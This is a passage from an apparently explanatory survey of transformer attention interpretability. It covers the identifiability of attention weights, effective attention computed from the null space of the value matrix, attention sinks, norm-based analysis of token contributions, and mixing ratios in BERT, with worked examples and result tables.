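Bhardwaj and colleagues first consider a simplified head that uses its scores directly as weights, without a softmax. Here the rank limit does not make the weights unique. One can choose d_k rows whose linear combinations give all the others, add a vector from the null space of T to each, and rebuild the remaining rows with the same combinations. The changed matrix has rank at most d_k and gives the same output. This construction fails in a real transformer because the softmax is not linear, so a linear combination of score rows does not become the same combination of weight rows.

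With a softmax, the limit applies to the scores and not to the weights themselves. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) demonstrates the difference with scores of low rank that become a full-rank matrix of weights if one multiplies them by a large enough constant before the softmax. To find out whether a head could produce a given map, one therefore has to reverse the softmax by taking logarithms:

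score of token j in row i = c_i + log A_ij.

The constant c_i can be any number, since only the differences between scores matter. Choosing the constants well lowers the rank by at most 1, so an arbitrary map of d_s tokens may need scores of rank d_s − 1. Attention can produce every valid map only if d_s − 1 ≤ d_k.

A small example shows how the limit works. Let a text have three tokens whose value vectors have a single entry, namely 0, 1 and 2, and let keys and queries also have a single entry. With keys of 0, 1 and 2 and queries of 0.69, 0 and 0, the head produces the weights

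- (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) for the first token,
- (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the second token,
- (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the third token.

The weighted sums are 10/7, 1 and 1. Replacing the second token's row with (1/6, 4/6, 1/6) also gives a sum of 1, so the new map is a valid alternative under the original proof. To produce it, the scores would have to be (0, 0.69, 1.39) for the first token and (0, 1.39, 0) for the second, after subtracting each row's first entry. When queries and keys have length 1, every row of scores is a multiple of the same list of keys, plus a constant. The subtraction removes the constant, so these two rows would have to be multiples of each other. They are not, so no queries and keys of length 1 can produce the new map.

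### One thousand alternatives per review

To test how often this happens, Bhardwaj and colleagues took IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. When d_v is 64, 66 tokens is the shortest length at which [T, 1] must have a null space. They ran each review through a trained classifier and built 1,000 alternative maps for it. For every row of a map, they combined the basis vectors of the null space using random coefficients between −10 and 10, then scaled the result so that no weight became negative. Every alternative map thus met the conditions in the proof by Brunner and colleagues.

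They then converted each map back into scores, choosing the constants so that the first column became zero, and measured the numerical rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues reported that all the score matrices had full rank. The column of zeros actually limits the rank to one less than the number of tokens, but that is still at least 65. The rank of the head's own scores cannot exceed 64, so the head could not have produced any of the alternative maps.

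The experiment shows that typical members of the set in the original proof are unreachable, but it does not rule out reachable members, and the three-token example has some. If the first token's row changes from (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) to (1/14, 6/14, 7/14) and the other two rows stay the same, the outputs are still 10/7, 1 and 1. Keys of 0, 1.79 and 1.95 with queries of 1, 0 and 0 produce this map. All three rows can vary independently without changing the outputs, but here only changes to the first row are reachable. Random changes to all three rows would practically never leave the second and third untouched, so a random sample of any size would almost certainly miss the reachable maps.

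Counting free numbers suggests that BERT-sized heads are in the same position. Queries and keys for d_s tokens contain 2 × d_s × d_k numbers. Of these, d_k² are redundant because of the invariance that Morrow describes, and another d_k are redundant because adding the same vector to every key shifts each row of scores by a constant. Keeping the output fixed imposes d_s × d_v conditions. The number of directions left over is

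d_k(2d_s − d_k − 1) − d_s d_v,

which equals 64(d_s − 65) when d_k and d_v are both 64. For 128 tokens, that leaves 4,032 of the 8,064 directions in the original proof. For 512 tokens it leaves 28,608 of 228,864. If the embeddings are linearly independent, so that suitable W^Q and W^K can produce any queries and keys, a typical map longer than 65 tokens still has infinitely many reachable alternatives. The rank limit makes the set much thinner without emptying it.

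Bhardwaj and colleagues only "postulate" the general claim that attention weights become more identifiable as keys get shorter. The count supports this claim. With d_v at 64 and d_k reduced to 32, the formula gives −1,056 at every text length, so there are more conditions than free numbers. A negative count makes alternative weights the exception, but it does not prove that the weights are unique, since particular texts can have special symmetries.

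Each of these alternatives applies to only one text. To produce it, the head would need a different W^Q and W^K, which would also change its maps for every other text. A BERT-base head has 98,304 query and key parameters, excluding biases, and keeping its output fixed on 12 texts of 128 tokens imposes as many conditions. So finding reachable alternatives to a map on one review gives little reason to think that training could have led to a different head with the same outputs on every text.

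The experiment also tested only for exact matches, since numerical rank counts even very small components of the scores. A head with shorter keys might approximate an alternative well enough for practical purposes. Likhosherstov and colleagues proved that deciding which maps a head can approximate is NP-hard for any fixed query length above 1, so there is probably no efficient general method. This holds even for a weak form of approximation in which the head only has to give the intended tokens more weight than the others. For sparse maps, they found that the query length that suffices grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

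That result does not make the original proof apply to BERT. For 512 tokens, the theorem's formula gives at least 622, however loose the tolerance, but BERT's queries have only 64 entries. The construction also chooses new embeddings to produce each map, which would change the value vectors and therefore T. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) examines a closer case, in which the keys stay fixed and fine-tuning adjusts only the queries. It proves that approximating maps with nearly all the weight on a few tokens can take a lower rank than matching their scores exactly, but the saving is only a constant factor in the family of maps it analyses.

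### An encoder with unique weights

Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed making attention weights more identifiable by shortening the keys or lengthening the value vectors. If the value vectors have at least as many entries as the longest text has tokens, T can have full rank and no null space. In the usual design, the length of the value vectors, d_v, is the embedding length divided by the number of heads, because the layer concatenates the heads' results. Their redesigned encoder gives every head value vectors as long as the embeddings, 512 entries, and adds the heads' results before applying a single output matrix.

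They compared the two designs on ten text classification datasets. Each model had a single encoder layer with eight heads, and they trained it from scratch for 20 epochs, starting from random embeddings. The table gives the test accuracy on five of the datasets for keys of length 1 and 64. IMDB and Yelp have reviews labelled positive or negative, SST has three sentiment classes, SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and Yahoo has ten topics.

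| Dataset | Regular, d_k = 1 | Regular, d_k = 64 | Redesigned, d_k = 1 | Redesigned, d_k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.884 | 0.803 | 0.888 | 0.877 |
| SST | 0.643 | 0.574 | 0.599 | 0.592 |
| SNLI | 0.675 | 0.659 | 0.683 | 0.663 |
| Yelp | 0.913 | 0.857 | 0.914 | 0.910 |
| Yahoo | 0.695 | 0.616 | 0.697 | 0.688 |

At d_k = 64, the redesigned encoder did better on all ten datasets. Its value matrices have eight times as many parameters, which Bhardwaj and colleagues mention as a possible reason, so this result is not evidence that identifiable weights improve accuracy. With keys of length 1, the regular encoder was about as accurate as the redesigned one on most datasets and clearly better on SST. The results do support the weaker claim that identifiable weights need not reduce accuracy on tasks like these.

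These results are weaker evidence about the models that people usually want to interpret. In the regular encoder, keys with a single entry worked better than keys with 64 on all ten datasets, which suggests that the tasks required little from attention. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect harder tasks to need longer keys, and other studies support this. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers could not learn a regression task from examples in their input unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the input data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared versions of BERT-large with the same number of parameters. Increasing the number of heads from 8 to 32, which shortens the keys from 128 entries to 32, lowered the F1 score on the question-answering dataset SQuAD from 90.89 to 90.45. Morrow describes the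 same trade-off, in which heads of rank 1 waste the fewest parameters but can express the fewest maps.

The redesigned encoder's value vectors could in theory keep the attention weights unique for texts of up to 512 tokens, but on IMDB reviews T had a null space beyond about 380. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to words with related meanings, which have similar vectors. In a longer text, one token's vector is more likely to be a linear combination of others.

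Even when attention weights are unique, very different weights can give almost the same output. Suppose two tokens have the value vectors (3, 1) and (3, 1.01). Weights of (0.9, 0.1) give (3, 1.001), and weights of (0.5, 0.5) give (3, 1.005). The outputs differ, so the weights are identifiable, but the difference of 0.004 is unlikely to affect anything later in the network. Rank and null space don't capture this because they identify only the changes in weights that leave the output exactly the same.

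### What the objection leaves standing

The rank limit weakens one argument against reading attention maps, which is that a model might have attended to other words and still made the same prediction. This argument is about what the head could have computed, so it requires weights that queries and keys can produce. Most of the alternatives in the original proof do not meet this requirement, and those that do may require a head that behaves differently on other texts.

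Brunner and colleagues defined effective attention, which subtracts from each row of the map the part that lies in the left null space of T. That part contributes exactly zero to the output, even if no head could produce the remainder on its own. The calculation uses only the head's actual weights and the actual T, both of which are known. It involves neither an alternative map nor the length of the keys, so the correction does not depend on how the dispute over reachable weights turns out.

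## 2020: effective attention, which removes the part of the weights with no effect

Brunner and colleagues defined effective attention as raw attention minus the part that cancels in the head's output:

effective attention = A − (projection of A onto the left null space of T).

They proposed it as a diagnostic tool to use alongside raw attention, and did not mean it to replace the raw map.

### The calculation

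The paper that introduced effective attention did not explain how to compute it. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, supplied a procedure based on the singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix T as U Σ Wᵀ. Each column of U is a list of token weights, and the columns are perpendicular unit vectors. Each column has a singular value in Σ, which is the length of the output a head would produce if it used that column as its attention weights. Columns with a singular value of zero therefore produce zero output, and together they span the left null space of T. The procedure has four steps.

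1. Compute the singular value decomposition of T.
2. Select the columns u₁, …, u_k of U whose singular values are zero or, in practice, below a small threshold.
3. For each row a of the map, compute the projection (a · u₁)u₁ + … + (a · u_k)u_k.
4. Subtract the projection from a.

Each head needs its own decomposition for each text, so BERT-base needs 144 per text. In Sun and Marasović's timings, this roughly doubled the evaluation time, for example from about 11 minutes to 21 on QNLI, a question-answering dataset with 5,400 test examples. They recommend using a subset of the data when speed matters.

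The same calculation has a compact form:

effective attention = A T T⁺.

Here T⁺ is the pseudoinverse of T, the closest equivalent to an inverse for a matrix that has none. It comes from the same decomposition, with the roles of U and W swapped and each nonzero singular value replaced by its reciprocal. In the product T T⁺, the singular values cancel with their reciprocals, leaving the projection onto the columns of U that have nonzero singular values. Those columns are perpendicular to the left null space, so projecting onto them gives the same result as step 4.

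Since A T is the head's output, effective attention is the output multiplied by T⁺, and one could calculate it without the raw weights. Two maps with the same output therefore have the same effective attention, so effective attention is identifiable even where raw attention is not. It also contains no information about queries and keys beyond what reached the output.

Among all rows that give this output, the effective row has the smallest sum of squares. Any other such row differs from it by a vector in the left null space. This vector is perpendicular to the effective row, so by Pythagoras's theorem the other row has a larger sum of squares.

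Sun and Marasović decompose the value matrix V = E W^V instead of T, which has twelve times as many columns. The result is the same if H has full row rank, meaning that none of its rows is a linear combination of the others. Multiplying a nonzero row vector by such an H never gives zero, so a row of weights cancels in T = V H exactly when it already cancels in V. In BERT-base, H has 64 rows of 768 entries, so the rows can easily be independent. If they are not, the left null space of T is larger than that of V, and decomposing V removes too little of the weights.

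### A sink and two words

Suppose a text consists of an attention sink with value 0 and two words with values 1 and 2. Let H be 1, so T is the column (0, 1, 2). If a query's raw weights are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the output is 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.15.

Only one column of U has a nonzero singular value, and it points along (0, 1, 2). Projecting the row onto it gives the effective weights (0.15 / 5) × (0, 1, 2) = (0, 0.03, 0.06), where 0.15 is the output and 5 is the squared length of (0, 1, 2). The output is still 0.03 × 1 + 0.06 × 2 = 0.15.

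The sink's weight has dropped from 0.9 to 0. Whenever a token's row of T is exactly zero, the token's weight becomes 0 in every row of the map, because any weight on it lies entirely in the left null space.

The two words had equal raw weights, but the second now has twice the weight of the first. The sink could have been removed without this change, since the row (0, 0.05, 0.05) also gives 0.15. However, that row has a sum of squares of 0.005, compared with 0.0045 for the effective row. The unequal weights therefore come from the choice to minimise the sum of squares. Minimising the plain sum of the weights instead would put 0.075 on the second word and nothing on the first.

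The effective weights sum to 0.09, so they are no longer shares of a whole. They can also be negative, as the sentence "dogs chase cats" from the first example shows. The raw row for "chase" was (0.67, 0.09, 0.24), and the left null space contained the multiples of (1, 0.5, −1). The projection is 0.211 × (1, 0.5, −1), and subtracting it leaves

- 0.459 on "dogs",
- −0.016 on "chase",
- 0.451 on "cats".

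The head's output is still (0.91, 0.42, 1.33). On the raw map, "dogs" has almost three times the weight of "cats", and on the corrected map their weights are nearly equal. Naim and Asher consider negative weights difficult or impossible to interpret, which led them to a variant whose rows still sum to 1.

An exact projection cannot produce effective weights larger than 1, although Sun and Marasović also mention such weights. The squares of the weights in a softmax row add up to at most 1, and a projection never increases this sum. The sum of the weights themselves can exceed 1. For example, if one token has the value 2 and four others have the value 1, a row with all its weight on the first token becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which sums to 1.5.

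Effective weights also depend on whether the values include their bias. Suppose the head in the sink example adds a bias of 1 to every value, so that the values are 1, 2 and 3 and the raw output rises by 1 to 1.15. If the bias counts as part of the values, the effective weights become (0.08, 0.16, 0.25) and the sink reappears. The definition of T by Brunner and colleagues avoids this because it leaves the bias out. However, a running model that uses effective weights computed without the bias must add the bias separately. Otherwise the bias is multiplied by the row sum of 0.09, so it adds only 0.09 instead of 1 and the output changes.

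### When the correction erases a choice

In the earlier example of two tokens with identical value vectors, the correction changed the weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), which hid the fact that the first key matched the query better. Tokens with identical rows of T always get identical effective weights. If a text mentions "dogs" twice and a head reliably attends to the nearer mention, the correction will hide this more the more similar the two mentions' value vectors are.

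Removing a sink can also hide which queries needed no change from attention. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* describes a small model trained on two kinds of query. For one kind, the correct result was the token's own vector, so attention had to add nothing. For the other, the correct result was zero, so attention had to change the vector. The queries that needed no change gave 99.29% of their attention to a dedicated sink with a value close to zero, and the others gave it 1.22%. Attention spread evenly over the 32 tokens would have given the sink about 3%. Replacing the sink's value with an ordinary one changed the output greatly.

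If the sink's value were exactly zero, effective attention would leave its column blank for both kinds of query. The rows of the queries that needed no change would be almost empty, which accurately shows how little information those queries received. But the map would no longer show that they had put their weight on the sink, which is the part of the mechanism the model had learned. Rescaling the corrected rows for display, so that the largest weight in each has the same colour, would also hide how little weight remained in them.

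### How much of its own weight a token keeps

The matrix T T⁺ has one row and one column per token. The entry in row i and column j is the fraction of token i's raw weight that the correction adds to token j. In the example with the values 0, 1 and 2, the matrix is as follows.

| Raw weight on | Added to the sink | Added to the first word | Added to the second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| sink | 0 | 0 | 0 |
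| first word | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| second word | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The first word's effective weight is 0.2 times its raw weight of 0.05 plus 0.4 times the second word's raw weight, also 0.05, which gives 0.03. The second word's effective weight is 0.8 times its own raw weight plus 0.4 times the first word's, which gives 0.06.

Each token keeps a share of its own weight equal to its diagonal entry (here 0, 0.2 or 0.8). In regression, statisticians call the same quantity leverage. It is 0 only if the token's row of T is zero, and 1 only if that row is not a linear combination of the other tokens' rows. Otherwise, a token keeps more if its row is long and points in a direction that few other rows share. If k tokens have identical rows, none of them keeps more than 1/k of its own weight.

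These shares always sum to the rank of T. For a BERT head with 64-entry value vectors, a full-rank T has rank 64, so the average share is 1 in a text of 64 tokens, 0.5 in one of 128 and 0.125 in one of 512.

A corrected map of a long text will therefore tend to look more even than the raw one, whatever the head is doing. Suppose a head puts almost all its weight on one token in a 512-token text, and that token keeps an average share. Its effective weight is 0.125. The sum of squares of the corrected row is also 0.125, so the other 511 tokens, which had almost no raw weight, now typically have weights of magnitude 0.015, some positive and some negative. Brunner and colleagues and Naim and Asher both remark that effective attention is more uniform than raw attention, and this arithmetic explains part of that uniformity.

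### Short texts and small vectors

If a text has no more tokens than the value vectors have entries, and T has full rank, the left null space contains only zero and the correction removes nothing, even when a token's value vector is very small. For example, suppose a sink has the value vector (0.001, 0) and a word has (0, 1). Raw weights of (0.9, 0.1) give the output (0.0009, 0.1), to which the sink contributes almost nothing. No other weights give exactly this output, so effective attention is also (0.9, 0.1). If the sink's vector were (0, 0), its effective weight would be 0.

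Small vectors lose their weight only when there are more tokens than available directions. With the values 0, 1 and 2, changing the sink's value from 0 to 0.01 would give it an effective weight of 0.0003, because the two words already cover the only available direction.

The distinction matters in practice because real sinks often have small but nonzero values. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured this in vision-language models, which process images together with text. In the model families with full attention, sinks received 0.29 to 0.77 of the attention within the image but contributed 0.03 to 0.16 of the output vector's length.

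Brunner and colleagues used the Pearson correlation to measure how closely the two maps agree in BERT. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, the maps were identical, so the correlation was 1. Beyond that length, it fell as the texts grew longer. They argue that this calls into question attention-based explanations of models with long inputs, such as those used for question answering with 512 tokens or document translation with 1,000.

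The falling correlation confirms the prediction of the rank calculation that the null space takes up a growing part of the attention weights in a trained model as texts get longer. It does not measure how often readers would draw a wrong conclusion from the raw map. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded from a similar plot that their measure, which includes the lengths of the vectors, differs from raw attention for both short and long texts. Effective attention, by contrast, offers no correction for short texts.

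Many texts in language benchmarks are short. The sentence pairs in the development set of MRPC, the paraphrase dataset that Brunner and colleagues used for their other experiments, average 58 tokens, so for a typical pair there may be nothing to remove. Programs often pad texts to the same length, and T must exclude the padding tokens. Including them could create a null space where the text has none, and the projection could then move weight onto the padding.

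In a decoder, the i-th corrected row should use only the first i rows of T, so each row needs its own projection. Projecting with the whole of T would give weight to later tokens, which the causal mask excludes. If the value vectors have 64 entries and the first 64 vectors are linearly independent, the correction leaves the first 64 rows of the map unchanged. A first-token sink with a small but nonzero value vector would then keep its dark column at the top of the corrected map and fade further down, even if the head used it in the same way throughout.

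### Where to set the threshold

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a singular value that should be zero usually comes out as a tiny positive number. For their rank measurements, Bhardwaj and colleagues set a threshold equal to the largest singular value of T times the machine precision (about 0.00000012) times the number of tokens or the embedding length, whichever is larger. With embeddings of 512 entries and texts of at most 512 tokens, a direction counts as null if its singular value is less than about 1/16,000 of the largest.

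A threshold this low only catches rounding errors. It works well for the part of the null space that the length of the text creates, because all singular values after the 64th are zero in theory. Decomposing V makes this part even easier to find. V has only 64 columns and so at most 64 singular values, and the remaining columns of U belong to the null space automatically. (Many programs offer a reduced decomposition that omits these columns. In that case one can project onto the columns that remain.)

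Discarding small but genuine singular values as well is a matter of judgement. In the earlier example, the two tokens have value vectors (3, 1) and (3, 1.01) and raw weights (0.9, 0.1), and the smaller singular value is 0.15% of the larger. The rounding threshold keeps the smaller value, giving effective weights of (0.9, 0.1), while a 1% threshold discards it, giving (0.5, 0.5). The output barely changes, from (3, 1.001) to about (2.999, 1.005), but the two maps look very different.

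The change in the output is never longer than the largest discarded singular value, because a softmax row has a length of at most 1. One could therefore choose the threshold by deciding how large an error in the head's output is acceptable. A higher threshold would also remove the sink with the vector (0.001, 0) from the short text above, but the remaining weights would no longer be effective attention in the original sense, since they would reproduce the output only approximately.

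*Which the Eye Fears* (2026), a study of unusually large activations in transformers, applies this approach to other matrices. It calls the strict null space "brittle for learned matrices" and instead defines an approximate null space by how much of a matrix's energy the remaining directions retain. For each feature (one entry of the input vector), it then computes the fraction of the feature's direction that lies in this approximate null space. This fraction corresponds to 1 minus the share that a token keeps, but is computed for features instead of tokens.

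### The vanished [SEP] peak

Brunner and colleagues used effective attention to re-examine the finding that had prompted the no-op hypothesis. They ran the Wikipedia segments from *What Does BERT Look At?* through BERT-base and computed each head's average raw attention and average effective attention to [CLS], [SEP], and periods and commas.

The raw weights showed the same peaks that Clark and colleagues had found. In effective attention, the [SEP] peak in the middle layers disappeared, and Brunner and colleagues report that the sharp peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12 did too. When they separated the attention to [SEP] by the type of token it came from, most of the raw weight again lay in the null space. They concluded that the [SEP] peak in the middle layers is irrelevant to the output, although some of the attention to [SEP] may still have an effect.

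Effective attention depends only on the head itself, so the peak must have vanished because of T. The earlier gradient test could not show whether the small effect of [SEP] arose in the head or later in the network.

Effective attention does not show how much [SEP] contributed to the output. Suppose ten tokens, one of them [SEP], all have the value 1, and a head gives a weight of 0.91 to [SEP] and 0.01 to each of the others. The effective weights are 0.1 for every token. The peak at [SEP] disappears because the other tokens could have supplied the same content, even though [SEP] supplied 91% of the weighted sum. Its disappearance shows that the head could have produced the same output without concentrating weight on [SEP]. To show that [SEP] contributed almost nothing, one also has to measure its transformed vector. Kobayashi and colleagues did this in the same year and found that the vector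 was short in almost all heads.

Brunner and colleagues also saw a more consistent pattern in the corrected weights, with periods and commas generally receiving more total attention than [CLS] and [SEP] across the layers. This is weak evidence that punctuation has a special role, because uniform weights would produce the same order. A segment has only one [CLS] and two [SEP] tokens, and two paragraphs of Wikipedia usually contain more periods and commas than that.

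### "Make" and "them"

Brunner and colleagues plotted the raw, effective and removed weights of one head in layer 4 to show how the correction can change the interpretation of attention weights. The input was a passage of about 100 words on "military brats", the children of people in the armed forces. The first sentence states that research has shown "them" to be better behaved than their civilian peers. The second gives possible reasons, including that "the mobility of teenagers might make them less likely to attract attention".

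The raw weights were mostly on [CLS] and [SEP] or close to the diagonal. All the weight on these delimiters was in the removed part, which also overlapped visibly with the effective part. The effective weights near the diagonal were still the largest but less dominant. The highest effective weight away from the diagonal linked "make" to the "them" of the first sentence, 48 positions earlier. Brunner and colleagues point out that this "them" refers to the same people as the object of "make", and suggest that the weights in the null space can obscure such connections.

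The link between "make" and the distant "them" could instead come from the correction itself, which evens out the weights of tokens with similar rows of T. The word directly after "make" is also "them", and if the head gave weight to it, the projection may have passed some of that weight to the distant one. The two tokens could well have similar vectors in layer 4, since Brunner and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that BERT's vectors stay close to the input embeddings up to that layer. They did not test this explanation, but one could do so by looking up the entry of T T⁺ that connects the two tokens.

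They warned against extrapolating from a single passage and presented it only as a proof of concept that the two kinds of map can differ in ways that matter. The caution was justified for [CLS], which kept its weight when Sun and Marasović repeated the comparison on five language tasks.

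## 2020 to 2022: weighting attention by what each token sends

Effective attention removes only weights that cancel exactly, so a token with a tiny value vector can keep a weight of 0.9. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-based analysis, which takes the size of the vectors into account. It replaces each attention weight by the length of the weighted, transformed vector that the token sends:

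contribution of token j = ‖α f(x_j)‖ = α × ‖f(x_j)‖.

Here α is the attention weight, x_j is the token's vector as it enters the layer, and f multiplies that vector by the value matrix and then the head matrix. Without the bias, f(x_j) is row j of T. The double bars mean the norm, or length: the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

In the earlier example, the sink has the value vector (0.001, 0) and a weight of 0.9, and the word has (0, 1) and a weight of 0.1. H leaves the vectors unchanged in this example and those below. The projection doesn't change the weights, so effective attention is also (0.9, 0.1). The norms of the weighted vectors are 0.0009 for the sink and 0.1 for the word, so the word accounts for 99% of the total, compared with 10% in the raw map.

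The two corrections behave the other way round when two tokens have the same value vector, (3, 1). Effective attention changes weights of (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5). The norms of the weighted vectors are 2.85 and 0.32, which keeps the nine-to-one ratio of the raw weights. Norm-based analysis measures what each token sent, even if another token could have sent the same thing.

The norm of α f(x_j) is also the size of the change in the head's output if the token's transformed vector were set to zero and all the attention weights stayed fixed. It does not predict the effect of deleting the token, which would also change the other weights. The sink's norm of 0.0009 measures how little the sink added to the output, but not how much its attention weight reduced the contributions of other tokens.

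Kobayashi and colleagues include the value bias in f. As with effective attention, this can make a sink reappear. For example, adding a bias of (0, 1) to both value vectors would change the norms to 0.9 for the sink and 0.2 for the word. Using the rows of T instead avoids this problem.

### Short vectors behind heavy weights

To find out whether vector lengths matter in practice, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had used. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For the vectors entering the layers, the standard deviation averaged only 12% of the mean, so most of the variation came from the value and head matrices.

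The raw weights showed the familiar peaks at [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas. When vector length was also counted, these tokens generally contributed little. The table gives the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length over all heads, where −1 would mean that the heaviest weights always go with the shortest vectors.

| Token receiving the weight | Correlation between weight and length |
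|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The paper's appendix describes the second quantity as the weighted length instead, but the head-by-head plots show the same inverse relationship between weight and unweighted length. This relationship is more direct evidence for the no-op hypothesis than the earlier gradient test, because it concerns the vectors themselves.

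Delimiters may be an extreme case of a broader pattern in which common words tend to send shorter vectors without receiving less attention. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in BERT's training data, with the most common first, and found that rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. The correlation with length was still 0.69 without delimiters, periods and commas. *HICD* (2025), a method for reducing false statements by large language models, adopts the argument that vector lengths limit how much frequent, uninformative words contribute.

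Kobayashi and colleagues compared the maps across text lengths and found that the norm-based map differed from raw attention even for short texts, where effective attention is the same as raw attention. This difference follows from the definitions, since vectors can differ in norm even in a short text, so it does not show that the norm-based map is more accurate.

Effective attention has been described as capturing only a binary effect, in which a weight either cancels or does not. This understates what it captures in long texts, where tokens can keep part of their weight.

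### Aligning German and English words

Translation offers an external check, because people can mark which words in the two languages correspond. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers of four heads each to translate German into English. They used proceedings of the European Parliament and repeated the training from five random starting points. After combining the heads in a layer, they selected the German word with the highest weight or the highest norm for every English word and compared the result with human alignments.

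At each step the decoder receives one English word and produces the next. When it receives "a" and must produce "student", the early layers attend to the German "ein" and the later ones to "Schüler". Kobayashi and colleagues therefore scored the alignments for both the input word and the output word. The table gives the alignment error rate in per cent, where lower is better.

| Method | Word received, best layer | Word received, mean of layers | Word produced, best layer | Word produced, mean of layers |
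|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 29.8 | 68.5 | 47.7 | 68.4 |
| Norms | 25.0 | 60.4 | 41.4 | 62.9 |

The dedicated alignment programs fast_align and GIZA++ had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0, so the norms fell between them without any training on alignment. The norms had a larger advantage over weights in a second model, which had eight heads per layer. In its best layer, the error rate for the word received was 26.3 with norms and 38.7 with weights.

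Part of the improvement came from the marker at the end of the German sentence, which often received heavy weight but sent a short vector. If an English word's highest weight fell on the marker, the scoring treated the word as unaligned. Kobayashi and colleagues think earlier studies probably excluded the marker. Excluding it is a simpler remedy and might narrow the gap.

Choosing the best layer requires human alignments, but norms can sometimes replace them. For the word received, the layer with the largest average norm was also the best layer. For the word produced, choosing the layer this way gave an error rate of 83.0. A large norm shows that a layer passes on a lot of content, but not which of the two words that content concerns.

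### Large vectors that cancel

A norm measures a vector's length but not its direction. Suppose three tokens have the value vectors (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (0, 1), and a head gives them weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The weighted vectors have norms of 4.5, 4.5 and 0.1, so the first two tokens seem to supply almost all of the output. But their weighted vectors cancel, so the output is (0, 0.1), which comes entirely from the third token.

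Effective attention handles this case correctly. The left null space contains the multiples of (1, 1, 0), and removing the projection of the weights onto it leaves (0, 0, 0.1). In a short text, however, the method can fail when the cancellation is even slightly inexact. If the vectors had a third entry and the second were (−10, 0, 0.01), the three would be linearly independent and the method would remove nothing.

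The large norms are still partly informative. Deleting the first token would change the remaining weights to 0.82 and 0.18 and the output to (−8.18, 0.18). Each of the first two tokens is therefore important given the other, although together they contribute nothing. A list of norms cannot show this because it contains only one unsigned number per token.

Cancellation can also occur between heads. For the word alignments, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore added up the vectors that a token sends through all the heads of a layer before measuring the length of the sum. This does not account for cancellation between different tokens.

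### Attention compared with a token's own vector

A map of one head, with or without norms, also omits the rest of the layer. A residual connection adds the combined output of the heads to the token's own vector. BERT then applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor, and adds a constant.

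Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the norms to the residual connection and layer normalization. Layer normalization divides every part of the sum by the same standard deviation, so its output can be split exactly into a vector for each token and a constant. The split does not predict what the output would be without a given token, because removing the token would also change the standard deviation.

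They then compared the context, meaning everything that comes from other tokens, with what comes from the token itself:

mixing ratio = length of context vector / (length of context vector + length of own vector).

If the context vector has length 1 and the token's own vector has length 4, the ratio is 20%. The table gives the average ratios for BERT-base and the related model RoBERTa-base on the Wikipedia segments.

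| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norms of the attention output | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half of the total given to the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Norms, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, with the residual connection and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

A token gets less than a fifth of its output from other tokens when the whole attention block is counted, though it seems to get almost everything from them when only the attention weights are considered. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to three causes: the value and head matrices tend to shrink vectors in BERT-base, much of the weight goes to tokens with short vectors, and layer normalisation reduces what comes from attention more than what comes through the residual connection.

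The small ratio helps explain why Kovaleva and colleagues could replace a head's learned weights with equal ones and do little harm. Context can still matter, because a short vector can determine a prediction if it points in the right direction. BERT also uses more context when it has to predict a hidden word. In the middle and deep layers, the ratio was 19% to 30% for the mask tokens that stand in for hidden words, compared with 15% to 20% overall.

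### A column does not stand for one word

Even a small amount of mixing accumulates over the layers. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers kept 81.2% of a token's vector, about 8% of the original would remain after the last layer, not counting anything that came back from other tokens.

Brunner and colleagues measured the accumulated mixing with a method called Hidden Token Attribution. For each vector inside BERT, the method computes the gradient with respect to every input token, which measures how strongly the vector responds to a small change in that token. A token's contribution is the size of its gradient divided by the total for all tokens. They applied the method to 408 sentence pairs from the paraphrase dataset MRPC.

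| After layer | Median contribution of a token to its own position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% |
| 6 | 14.4% |
| 12 | 10.7% |

In the first three layers, a token always contributed more to its own position than any other token did. Another token was the largest contributor at 18% of positions by layer 6 and at 30% in the last two layers. A column labelled "dogs" in a late layer's map therefore shows the weight given to the mixture of many words at that position.

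The first figure can be consistent with a mixing ratio below 20% because Hidden Token Attribution adds up the sizes of the separate contributions, while the mixing ratio measures the size of their combined vector. Suppose a token's own vector has length 1 and 57 others each contribute a vector of length 0.03, all perpendicular to one another. Adding the lengths gives 1.71 for the context, so the token's own share is 37%. Adding the vectors first gives a context vector of length 0.23, so the token's own share is 82%. The gradients used in Hidden Token Attribution also cover the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer, and they leave out the size of the input vector, an omission that Kobayashi and colleagues object to.

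Mixing does not erase a token's identity. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn BERT's final vectors back into input embeddings, and the nearest input token in the same text was the right one 93% of the time. A column label therefore usually identifies the word a vector started from, but it does not reliably show how much of the vector's content comes from that word.

### Multiplying the maps together

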